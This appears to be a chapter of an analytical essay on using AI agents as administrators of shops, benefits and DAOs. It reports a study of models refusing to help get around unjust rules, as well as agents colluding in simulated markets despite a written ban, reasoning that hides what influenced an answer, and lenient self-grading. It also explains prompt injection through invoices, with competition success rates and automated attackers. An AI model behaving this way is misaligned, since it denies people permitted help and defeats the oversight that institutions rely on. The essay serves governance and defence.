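The most detailed account of an agent in charge of money outside DAOs comes from a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had a Claude model run the shop for about a month in early 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat message. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves on its instructions and could step in.

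Claudius's instructions were to make a profit, but the value of its business fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains why. Claudius sold tungsten cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, at a loss. It gave discount codes to people who asked nicely. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but resumed them within days. It also turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

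These mistakes are very different from those of a rigid program. A vending machine charges everyone the listed price, whatever their circumstances, but Claudius could consider each request on its merits, and customers found it easy to persuade. When somebody explained the case against the discounts, Claudius understood it but changed its behavior only briefly.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models did much better, and weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius had better tools for tracking costs and customers, and it had to check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. Anthropic found such procedures especially helpful. It also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to enforce financial discipline. This helped less, because Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A supervisor built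 on the same kind of model as the agent it supervises may well share its weaknesses.

Wall Street Journal reporters who were trying to break the system gave it a harder test than friendly colleagues had. In late 2025, they tried a version of the shop in their newsroom and persuaded its agents to give away most of the stock, including a PlayStation. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The losses were small because the agents had little money to lose. Current models are far more capable, so the shop is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes to look for than of how often agents make them now.

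In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant, as the minister who would make public procurement free of corruption. Until then, Diella had helped people find and obtain documents on the government's website. Rama said it would take over decisions on tenders step by step, but the government did not explain how people would check those decisions or stop someone from manipulating the system. The appointment is therefore evidence only of a political promise. To show that an AI can award contracts fairly, Albania would need to publish Diella's decisions, the reasons for them and the losing bids.

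The US Department of Veterans Affairs used AI to decide which contracts it could do without. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had written a program that used a language model to label contracts the department could cancel as "munchable". It labelled more than 2,000 this way. The program only sorted documents and had no power to cancel anything, so it was not an agent.

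The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so the model could easily miss what the department was buying. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. Its instructions were to judge whether the department's own staff could do the work, but it had no information about how many staff there were or what they could do. A person given the same few pages and instructions would also have had to guess.

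The department said that its staff reviewed the results before cancelling anything, and the engineer told ProPublica that nobody should simply do what the code said. ProPublica nevertheless found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The AI may not have caused those cancellations, because officials under pressure to save money might have made the same choices without it. But Michigan's fraud cases give reason to doubt that human review was enough, since staff there were involved in thousands of wrong findings that a computer had flagged.

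### How much can these cases support?

Humans made the decisions that departed furthest from what people had approved. Event Horizon's team replaced the voters, and an engineer decided how much of each contract a model would see. The clearest example of an agent straying from its task by its own choices is Claudius, which was too generous to customers. This is too little evidence to tell whether agents stray from their mandates more often than human delegates do.

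A better-supported explanation for why the damage stayed small is that there were limits on what the agents controlled. Arbitrum could recall the votes it had lent, and Claudius had a tiny budget. Neither case shows what would happen if an agent decided someone's benefits or debts. A mistake there would harm a person who never agreed to the experiment and may not be able to wait for a correction.

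The most useful missing measurement is how often the agents voted as their users would have. Event Horizon could easily have collected it by asking a random sample of its 200 or so users how they would vote on a proposal before showing them their agent's choice. A few rounds would have shown the actual accuracy, in place of the hypothetical 90%, whether the mistakes leaned in one direction, and how many users still cared enough to answer.

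## Does an agent that can read a rule's purpose avoid rigidity?

An agent can avoid the simplest kind of rigidity, because it can consider facts that no programmer thought of. Whether it acts on them depends heavily on its instructions. In experiments, models told to apply the law have mostly applied it more strictly than human judges did.

### The case for flexible agents

Much of the harm in automated benefits systems came from software that could use only a few facts about each case. A language model that read the same files would probably have noticed that a person in Arkansas recorded as having no foot problems had in fact lost a foot, or that a Robodebt claimant's job had ended halfway through the year. It could also ask the claimant what had happened, or pass the case to a person when a rule seemed to produce an absurd result.

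This argument is stronger because an agent could read every file cheaply. Robodebt largely did without officers because they would have needed decades to check every discrepancy. If institutions accepted rigid rules only because they could not afford to have staff consider each case, they may no longer need those rules.

An agent that refers cases to people still needs staff to review them. If an agent had referred one in ten of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly cases to a person, officers would have received 2,000 files a week, about five times as many as they handled before automation. An agency that bought the agent to save money would be tempted to discourage referrals or leave them unread.

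### Schneider's constitutional agents

In *Constitutional agents for online governance* (2026), the media scholar Nathan Schneider describes changing his mind about fixed code. Schneider wants to end what he calls "implicit feudalism", in which the administrators of an online community hold nearly all the power. He used to think ending it required deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The software would control the server, and members could extend the software with modules, such as one for voting out an administrator. Technicians would then be unable to ignore a vote. At Social.coop, a cooperative social network, the technical team sometimes carries out members' decisions slowly or not at all.

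Schneider gives several reasons for abandoning deterministic foundations. The software is hard to build, and few communities have adopted it. DAOs with similar foundations suffered hacks, and people obeyed clear rules while defeating their purpose. Complicated modules also return power to technical experts. Meanwhile, Anthropic was guiding its Claude models with an essay of nearly 30,000 words instead of a long list of commands. Users of a program called OpenClaw were letting agents run their computers from written instructions, sometimes with chaotic results.

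Schneider now imagines each community writing a constitution in ordinary language, which a bot with administrator's powers would interpret and carry out. The constitution could set the number of votes needed to amend it and describe the community's values to guide the bot in cases nobody foresaw. Schneider would keep some deterministic checks, such as a supermajority vote that overrides the bot.

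Schneider reached this conclusion reluctantly. Models carry biases from their training, and research by his colleagues suggests that using AI in governance mostly gives people the new job of managing bots. His plan also leaves open who would enforce an override. If the bot controls the server and counts the votes, members can overrule it only with its cooperation. If separate software counts the votes and can remove the bot, the community still relies on deterministic code, though much less of it. That may be the better design, since a short program with one function is easier to check than a set of modules.

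### Do models follow the law or do justice?

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, a study first released in January 2025, repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. Each participant decided the appeal of a commander convicted of aiding war crimes. Some read about a remorseful defendant who later worked for reconciliation, others about one who mocked the court. The difference was meant to be legally irrelevant. Some received an earlier ruling that supported the conviction, and others received one that pointed to overturning it. Posner and Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, with the longest documents summarised. The differences they report imply these approximate results:

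| Share who upheld the conviction | Earlier ruling supported conviction | Earlier ruling pointed to overturning it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 65% | 86% |
| Students | 92% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |

When the ruling supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. Posner and Saran then told the model to take sympathy into account because it influences real judges. The model mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, who looks beyond formal rules to the consequences of a decision, it reached the same result with a new justification.

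Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-4o a better judge, because it decided much as the students did and few people would want students as judges. But they assume that the judges had good reasons to depart from the earlier ruling, and none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their explanations. The experiment is also weak evidence about rigidity, because ignoring an irrelevant fact is different from ignoring a relevant one that a rule leaves out.

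A second experiment, in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), included a possible injustice. A woman had been badly injured in a car crash, and a court had valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. In the case, Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap. Decision-makers had to choose which state's law to apply. Some were given a fixed rule, which selected the state where the accident happened. Others were given a standard, which selected the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Posner and Saran took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

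OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the 61 federal judges in the original experiment. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while the other models scored between 50% and 92%. The judges tended to avoid the cap. Only about 15 of them faced a situation where the standard pointed to it, and no more than a third of those judges applied it.

Posner and Saran think the standard allowed more than one answer, so some of the judges' departures may have been a proper use of discretion. GPT-5 in effect treated the standard as a rule. Some of the less capable models avoided the cap more often, as the judges had. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the two top-scoring models, but these results give no reason to expect a more capable model to be more lenient.

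Instructions can change this behaviour. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals across about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. Some prompts made the models less strict, but they remained far more rigid than people. Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes a similar gap in contract disputes. People sometimes agreed to share a loss when the other side faced real hardship, but GPT-4o almost never did.

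A model may also recognise that a rule is bad and still enforce it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or open to a justified exception. The models considered the case against the rule 57.5% of the time, but declined to help 75.4% of the time. They declined in 59.6% of cases where helping required no dangerous knowledge.

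An agent in an official role might be more willing to make exceptions, since granting one with an agency's authority is different from helping a stranger evade a rule. Making a model more lenient doesn't necessarily improve its judgement, though. Grok 4 helped most often, in 58% of these cases, but it also helped people evade a third of the rules that deserved to be followed.

### Does the same case get the same answer?

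A flexible agent should still treat identical cases alike. Posner and Saran describe a test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who repeatedly asked models which side should win a legal dispute. Some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half the questions, even with the randomness setting at zero. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each in 2,000 wordings, and found that the wording changed the answers.

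The order of evidence can also affect a model's judgement. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) varied whether models saw the evidence of guilt or of innocence first in simple criminal cases. The order affected GPT-4o's judgements and, less strongly, those of the newer GPT-5.2. Telling the models how to avoid the bias did not reliably remove it. People have similar biases, so replacing an official with an agent would not necessarily introduce a new problem.

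GPT-5, by contrast, reached the same result in every run of the car-crash case, even after Posner and Saran changed its instructions. One likely explanation is that current models are consistent when the materials clearly favour one answer and less consistent in close cases, where flexibility matters most.

Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't always help. In *The Cognitive Penalty*, Rizvi (2026) had a small model review 21 DAO proposals 20 times each. The model was perfectly consistent when it answered immediately, but its consistency fell to 72.6% when it reasoned first, mainly because more than a quarter of those runs never produced a valid answer. Larger models may not have this problem.

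Models can still be more consistent than the people they might replace. Katz and Zamir found far less variation among models than among humans. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model chose criminal sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges did. This is good evidence that models could treat defendants more equally, but not that the sentences were right, because the judges' average could be too harsh or too lenient.

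### A form that arrives a day late

Suppose a claimant must return a form by 1 June to keep receiving benefits. The claimant goes into hospital on 30 May, leaves on 2 June and hands in the form that day with a letter from the hospital. The law lets the agency accept a late form if there is "good cause".

A coded rule compares the two dates and stops the benefit. The programmer could add an exception for claimants in hospital, but it would not cover a parent whose child was in hospital. A reviewer can see exactly why the claimant lost the benefit and find everyone else affected by the same line of code.

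A human official reads the letter and probably accepts the form. A stricter colleague might refuse it because the claimant could have sent it earlier. The reviewer can read the official's notes and question the official, but can't be certain whether the letter changed the decision.

An agent whose instructions mention only the deadline might express sympathy and still stop the benefit. If its instructions include the good-cause provision, it would probably accept the late form, and with access to hospital records it could also check the dates.

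The agent is more likely to make a mistake if the exception has exceptions of its own. For example, a hospital stay might not count if a relative could have delivered the form, unless the relative was also ill. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading models answered all 43 of its simpler eligibility questions correctly but struggled with nested exceptions. A conventional program could handle these reliably once someone had written them out.

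The agent's written explanation may not help the reviewer much. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), Posner warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. Even a correct decision doesn't prove that the agent used the agency's rule.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, then deleted the rule meant to decide each case. Only about 5% of the verdicts changed. Many of the cases were probably easy to decide without the rule, and the models followed it closely when they needed it. These were fairly old, freely available models, so the newest ones may behave differently.

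A reviewer could use the same method on the late form. They could run the case again without the hospital letter, or without the good-cause provision, to see whether either one affected the result. Moving the letter to the end of the file would show whether the order mattered. Running each version several times would help separate a real effect from chance. Nobody can repeat a human decision this way, because the official will remember the case. But the agency must have kept the full instructions and documents, and still have access to the same version of the model.

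### Where the discretion goes

Automation moved discretion from officials to software designers, and an agent brings some of it back to individual cases. But the agent's judgment of what counts as good cause comes partly from training that the agency did not carry out and can't easily inspect.

Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, therefore calls the choice of a model "an exercise of legal judgment". Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, but the car-crash experiment supports the point. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, always gave the designers' answer under the standard and never under the fixed rule, whereas GPT-5 always gave it under both. An agency that replaced one model with the other could change people's results even if the law stayed the same.

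An agent's discretion makes decisions harder to predict. A claimant can read a deadline and know what will happen if the form is late, but can't tell from the words "good cause" whether an agent will accept a cancelled bus as an excuse. Human officials create the same uncertainty, though claimants' advisers can learn over time what an office usually accepts. What they learn about an agent may no longer be true after its supplier updates the model.

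An agent that considers a rule's purpose may also treat people less equally. Suppose two claimants miss a deadline because they were in hospital. If wording affects the agent's decision, the one who explains it well could succeed while the other fails, and a dishonest claimant could invent the same story. A fixed deadline would treat all three alike, but it would also penalize the two who were in hospital.

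### A flexible agent in a rigid institution

An agency may use one model for every case. Suppose 10,000 people a year return their benefit forms late because they were in hospital, and one official in ten would refuse them. If each official handles a similar number of cases, about 1,000 people lose their benefits, but they can point to others in the same position who kept theirs. A single model that defines good cause for lateness too narrowly could refuse all 10,000, and none of them could point to a more generous decision.

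A model that interprets good cause correctly would spare the 1,000 people whom the stricter officials refused. A shared mistake is also easier to correct once the agency admits it, as Robodebt's refunds showed. But disagreement among officials can reveal a mistake that would stay hidden if one model made every decision. Posner and Saran similarly think differences among human judges may be a strength that models can't yet reproduce.

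An institution can also be rigid because nobody is allowed to change the agent's instructions. The agent might note in every file that the claimant was in hospital and still have to stop the benefit. An agent told to accept averaged income as proof of a debt could have described the flaw in thousands of Robodebt cases and still sent out the bills. Warnings from Robodebt's own staff did not stop the debts either.

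To correct such a rule, the agency needs someone who reads the agent's warnings and can act on them. Members of one of Schneider's online communities could vote to change their bot's constitution, but benefit claimants cannot vote on an agency's instructions.

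## How could an AI administrator be exploited?

An agent flexible enough to accept a good excuse may also accept a false one. It can also mistake text in a document for an order, a weakness that neither a coded rule nor a human official shares.

### Splitting the bill, telling a story, planting an order

Suppose a council pays up to $500 towards each emergency home repair. If a program automatically pays every invoice within the limit, a landlord with a $2,000 bill can split it into four $500 invoices and have the whole bill paid. Each invoice meets the coded condition, so the landlord doesn't have to convince anyone, and the trick works until somebody rewrites the rule.

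A human official would probably notice if a landlord submitted four invoices for one roof. The landlord would then have to explain them, perhaps by claiming that four different builders did the work, and a sceptical official might ask for the builders' names.

An agent could notice the four invoices too, but the landlord can try the same story on it. Customers of Anthropic's office shop got discounts from its agent just by asking nicely. Newer models aren't always harder to persuade. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify, although it ignored explicit limits less often than earlier models. A flat ban on paying without an invoice might therefore be harder to get around than a rule that lets "a manager" waive the requirement.

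The landlord could also plant an instruction to the agent in the invoice, in text too faint for a person to see. This is called prompt injection. The council's instructions and the landlord's invoice both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which to obey. Developers train models not to follow instructions in outside documents, but training only makes models less likely to do so. An official who found a note in an invoice demanding approval would not mistake it for a manager's order, and would have good reason to suspect the landlord.

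### How often does prompt injection work?

Security researchers have found such weaknesses in workplace products. One weakness, EchoLeak, could have let an attacker extract private data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant without the user clicking on anything.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models from 2025. Each contestant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page, and tried to use it to make the agent do something harmful that its user had not asked for. In nearly every scenario, the attack succeeded only if the agent's final message also gave no sign that anything was wrong. In one scenario, the contestant had to make the agent mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

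About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Unlike most real attackers, the contestants could see the agent's conversation with its user and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn to succeed, so the results don't cover attackers who adjust their approach as the agent responds.

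Gray Swan, the testing firm that organised the competition, has since turned the attacks from the competition into a regular test. In Anthropic's results for 2026 models, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 tries was 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the other companies' models fell between 24% and 53%. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct attacks but 97.13% for resisting those hidden in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The second figure matters more to an agency whose agent reads claimants' letters. Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, so their scores can't be used to rank the models.

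A low score also depends on which attacks the testers tried. Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% when it came out, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The later figure of 4.8% comes from a version of the test with new scenarios and hundreds of new attacks.

Gray Swan has also built an automated attacker that improves with practice. The latest version trained on 40 programming scenarios and then made 200 attempts at each. Without added protection, 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Detectors that check incoming text for planted instructions cut this to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Real attackers could rarely practice on the exact task or try 200 times without anyone noticing, so these figures are close to the worst case.

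All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in that test went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's filters pass requests that may involve hacking to the older model, and they did so with about 64% of the requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though these may have contained weaker attacks, since the filters had already removed the most suspicious requests. Even so, an agency that buys a strong model and sends some of its cases to a cheaper or older one should judge its security by the weaker of the two.

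Defenses against prompt injection are improving. Anthropic combines its detectors with a second filter that can block dangerous actions, and with both in place no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 web-browsing scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. An agency can reasonably plan for attacks to become rare, but it would be rash to let an agent pay out large sums on the assumption that they will stop.

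### One trick, many copies

A human official who believes a false story makes one mistake, and the next official may not believe it. If the story persuades one official in 20, a fraudster who tells it to 1,000 officials gets about 50 payments and 950 refusals, any of which could lead to an investigation.

Suppose the agent that replaces the officials is much harder to fool, and only one wording in 1,000 works on it. A fraudster who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it in every later claim. If the agency uses a model that anyone can buy, the fraudster can do much of the searching in private. The agent's error rate on ordinary claims would be a poor measure of this risk, because the fraudster keeps only the wording that works.

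In practice, the same injected text may not work in a different file or alongside different instructions from the agency, and hundreds of similar claims would be easy to spot. Once the agency found the method, it could block it everywhere and search its records for the fraudulent payments. But a successful injection can also make the AI agent conceal what it did, which gives the fraudster more time.

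Buying models from several suppliers would only partly help. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. They also published 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, a Chinese model, but failed against every proprietary model. An agency that used two unrelated models would stop some attacks, but not the most general ones.

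Shared models can also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. Researchers call dependence on the same system "algorithmic monoculture". The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that employers who all adopt one hiring algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. When employers judge separately, one may spot a good candidate whom another has missed, but employers who share an algorithm all miss the same person. Similarly, if one agency's agent wrongly suspects a claimant of fraud, the agents at every other agency that uses the model could do the same.

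A model that audits its own copies may also favour them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded records of an AI's behaviour slightly more leniently when told that a Claude model had produced them. An institution that has one copy approve payments and another audit them would not want even a small bias of this kind.

### Attackers have agents too

People who want to exploit an institution can also use AI agents to look for its weaknesses. Smart contracts are a good place to measure how well agents do this, because the code is public and a flaw can be valued by how much money someone could take.

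In a 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020 and let ten models attack copies of them in a simulator. Together the models broke into 207. The models' training data might have included some of the real attacks, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after that data ended. Three of the models broke into 19 of these, more than half, and took $4.6 million in simulated money. The number of successes is a better measure of skill than the total taken, because two contracts accounted for 92% of the money.

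Every contract in that collection had a known flaw, whereas an attacker normally has to find one first. The researchers therefore had two models examine 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The profit was tiny, but it showed that an attacker could cover the cost of searching thousands of contracts that no skilled person would bother to read.

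Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts whose hacks became public in 2026. Given eight tries at each, Claude Mythos Preview broke into all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a separate test based on 117 serious flaws, mostly from auditing contests. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was released about six months earlier. OpenAI cautions that widely used contracts get far more scrutiny than the ones in its test and may be harder to break.

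An agent could also search thousands of DAOs for voting rules as weak as BonkDAO's and pick out the DAOs whose treasuries are worth more than the votes needed to control them. Dormant projects would be the most exposed, since they have so far been protected partly by how few people had a reason to look at them.

### When agents are told not to collude

Several agents can also get around a rule together without hacking any system. Suppose a city runs an auction for road repairs, and each bidder uses an agent. The agents might learn, without exchanging messages, to leave certain districts to each other, which would raise the price the city pays.

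*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of behaviour in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much to make of each of two products. The more they made of a product, the lower its price. The models saw past quantities, prices and profits but could not talk to each other. Both firms could charge more if each made mostly one product and left the other product to its rival.

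The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, according to how much further the firms had divided the market than independent competitors would. They compared three sets of rules:

- **No rule:** each model simply tried to make a profit.
- **Written ban:** the models' instructions also prohibited collusion and dividing the market.
- **Enforced penalties:** a conventional program watched the market for signs of collusion. It could issue a warning, take between 35% and all of a firm's profit for the round, or suspend the firm. A firm that went back to competing could have its penalties reduced. Every round, the models received a notice of their status and what they risked.

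Each set of rules had 90 runs, divided equally among three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

On average, the written ban made little difference to collusion, though two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as identical pairs, so the city could not rely on its bidders using different models to prevent collusion.

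The researchers say penalties work by making collusion unprofitable, which happens when the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught is at least as large as the extra profit. If colluding earns an extra $100 and the program catches it half the time, the penalty has to be at least $200. By this explanation, penalties can deter a model that pursues profit even if it has no regard for the rule. But the models did not stop colluding at the first threat. The program penalised or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, and imposed 427 fines in all.

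The experiment probably overstates how well penalties would work elsewhere. The program checked for some of the same signs the researchers used to score collusion, so a model could have lowered its score by learning to avoid those signs. The researchers acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. The models also learned from the notices what the program was monitoring and how to recover from a penalty, so the improvement may have come partly from clearer guidance. The experiment used small, fast models from 2025, which may follow instructions less well than current models. The result is still a good reason not to treat a sentence in an agent's instructions as a control, particularly when the agent can gain by breaking it.

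### Can agents defend an institution?

An institution can use the same technology to protect itself. An agent could read every claim, compare invoices across years and notice that the same builder had repaired the same roof four times. A DAO could also check its own code for $1.22 per contract before putting money at risk, while the code is still easy to change. Xiao and colleagues released their collection of contracts partly so that developers could run such checks.

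Members of a DAO could have an agent review every proposal. The agent would list what the proposal's code would transfer or change, and compare that list with the proposal's description. At BonkDAO, this would have exposed the hidden transfer. The Tornado Cash attack would have been harder to catch, because the attacker replaced the approved program after the vote.

Some evidence suggests that even a small model can spot a harmful clause. Rizvi took ten genuine proposals from the Optimism DAO and added a clause, presented as a sustainability measure, that let the foundation take tokens from members who had not voted for six months. When the model answered immediately, it rejected all the altered proposals in every run and approved all the originals. When it reasoned first, the rejection rate fell to 68.5% because some answers were unfinished, though it approved an altered proposal in only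 three of 200 runs. But every altered proposal contained the same clause, written in plain language. A real attacker would vary the wording and hide the harmful part in code, and might also plant instructions for the reviewing agent.

Defence is harder than attack in one respect, because a defender has to find every flaw and an attacker needs only one. In OpenAI's test, agents were worse at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. They sometimes stopped after finding one problem and struggled to remove a subtle flaw without breaking the rest of the program. That gap may narrow as models improve, and defenders can check the same code with several agents.

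Finding a flaw also helps only if somebody can act on it. Xiao and colleagues' agents discovered new flaws in two contracts. The researchers could not find any way to contact the developer of one contract, and four days after the discovery, a real attacker used the same flaw to take about $1,000. The developers of the other did not reply, but a volunteer rescued the money and returned it to its owners.

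In a benefits agency, checks meant to stop people from deceiving an AI agent can also harm honest claimants. An agent that checks every claim will wrongly suspect some of them, and Michigan's agency harmed people by treating its software's suspicions as findings. Stricter checks will require more honest people with unusual stories to prove their stories are true.

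## Would people have recourse against an AI administrator?

An AI agent that refuses an honest claimant can explain the decision at once, in plain language, and answer questions about it. An appeal can still fail if the explanation is untrue, or if the reviewer can't or won't disagree with the agent. A claimant who wins may also find that nobody has to pay for the harm.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

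Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists two common failures: giving reasons that don't reflect that process, and leaving out something that affected the answer.

Researchers can test for omissions by planting a hint. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, so they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models often mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) notes that reordering the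 options can also change a model's answer without changing its stated reasons.

A benefits file can contain hints too. Suppose an official once wrote "possible fraud" on a claimant's file, and an agent later refuses a claim, citing missing receipts. If the agent refused the claim because of the note, the claimant could submit every receipt and still lose.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that a model's written reasoning is more reliable when the model can't do the task without it. It also cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agent's written reasoning is therefore probably more trustworthy for a complicated income calculation than for a judgement about whether someone is honest, which the agent could reach without writing anything down. Reasoning models tend to give more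 faithful accounts of their reasoning than other models, but *Lie to Me* (2026) points to evidence that an account can appear faithful and still omit important factors.

People also invent reasons after making up their minds, but an appeal can often still work. A tribunal mainly asks whether the stated reason justifies the decision. A late form, for example, can justify a refusal regardless of why the official first looked at it. The real cause matters more when it is an unlawful ground, such as the claimant's nationality, or when the agency needs to find everyone else affected by the same mistake.

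A reviewer can check an agent's stated reason by rerunning the case with that factor changed, as *Position* (2026) describes. If an agent gives an undated medical letter as its reason for refusing a claim, but still refuses once the date is added, the missing date did not decide the case. But the claimant can't run this test without access to the agency's system and records. Britain's postmasters were convicted partly because they lacked that kind of access to Horizon.

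### Will a human reviewer disagree?

Many governments rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. People often can't do the checking the policies expect. The promise of a human check also makes a faulty system look safe, which helps an agency justify using it. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the front-line worker who approved the result. Green later said that one reason checks fail is that the people doing them have many cases and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

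Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed human checks work. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process. An agency could test the checks inexpensively by slipping known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch.

Experiments suggest that people don't simply defer to computers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran three in the Netherlands, in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants thought the prediction came from an algorithm, and others thought it came from human experts. The first two studies, with 605 and 904 people, found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. In the second, however, participants were more likely to accept a low prediction when the teacher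 belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether they thought it came from the algorithm or the experts.

In the third study, 1,345 civil servants followed the algorithm less than the experts. They did not show the ethnic bias, perhaps because the childcare benefits affair had recently made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers followed a mock predictive policing system when its advice matched their own judgement. Explanations did not affect how much they trusted it.

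These results weaken the claim that officials will approve whatever a computer produces, but they don't remove Green's concern. A reviewer who shares the agent's suspicion of a claimant is unlikely to correct the agent. The Dutch participants also had the conflicting evidence in front of them, whereas an official who reads only an agent's summary of a file may never see the document that contradicts the summary. That may help explain how human checks can fail as badly as Michigan's did, even if officials are willing to disagree with a computer.

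A language model's advice may be harder to resist than a bare score because it can come with arguments. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors used advice from ChatGPT to diagnose patients described in written cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors did worse than those whose advice was sound, although all of them had taken a course in using AI. This shows that training alone may not be enough for people to catch a model's mistakes. It doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without AI, and diagnosing a patient is different from reviewing an appeal.

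### What does European law require?

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to face decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the automated decision, the person explicitly consents to it or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on the third, for which the authorising law must provide suitable safeguards of its own.

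The rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an organisation could seemingly avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which would not fully explain how it calculated its scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the bank would have to explain the score, and it might not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

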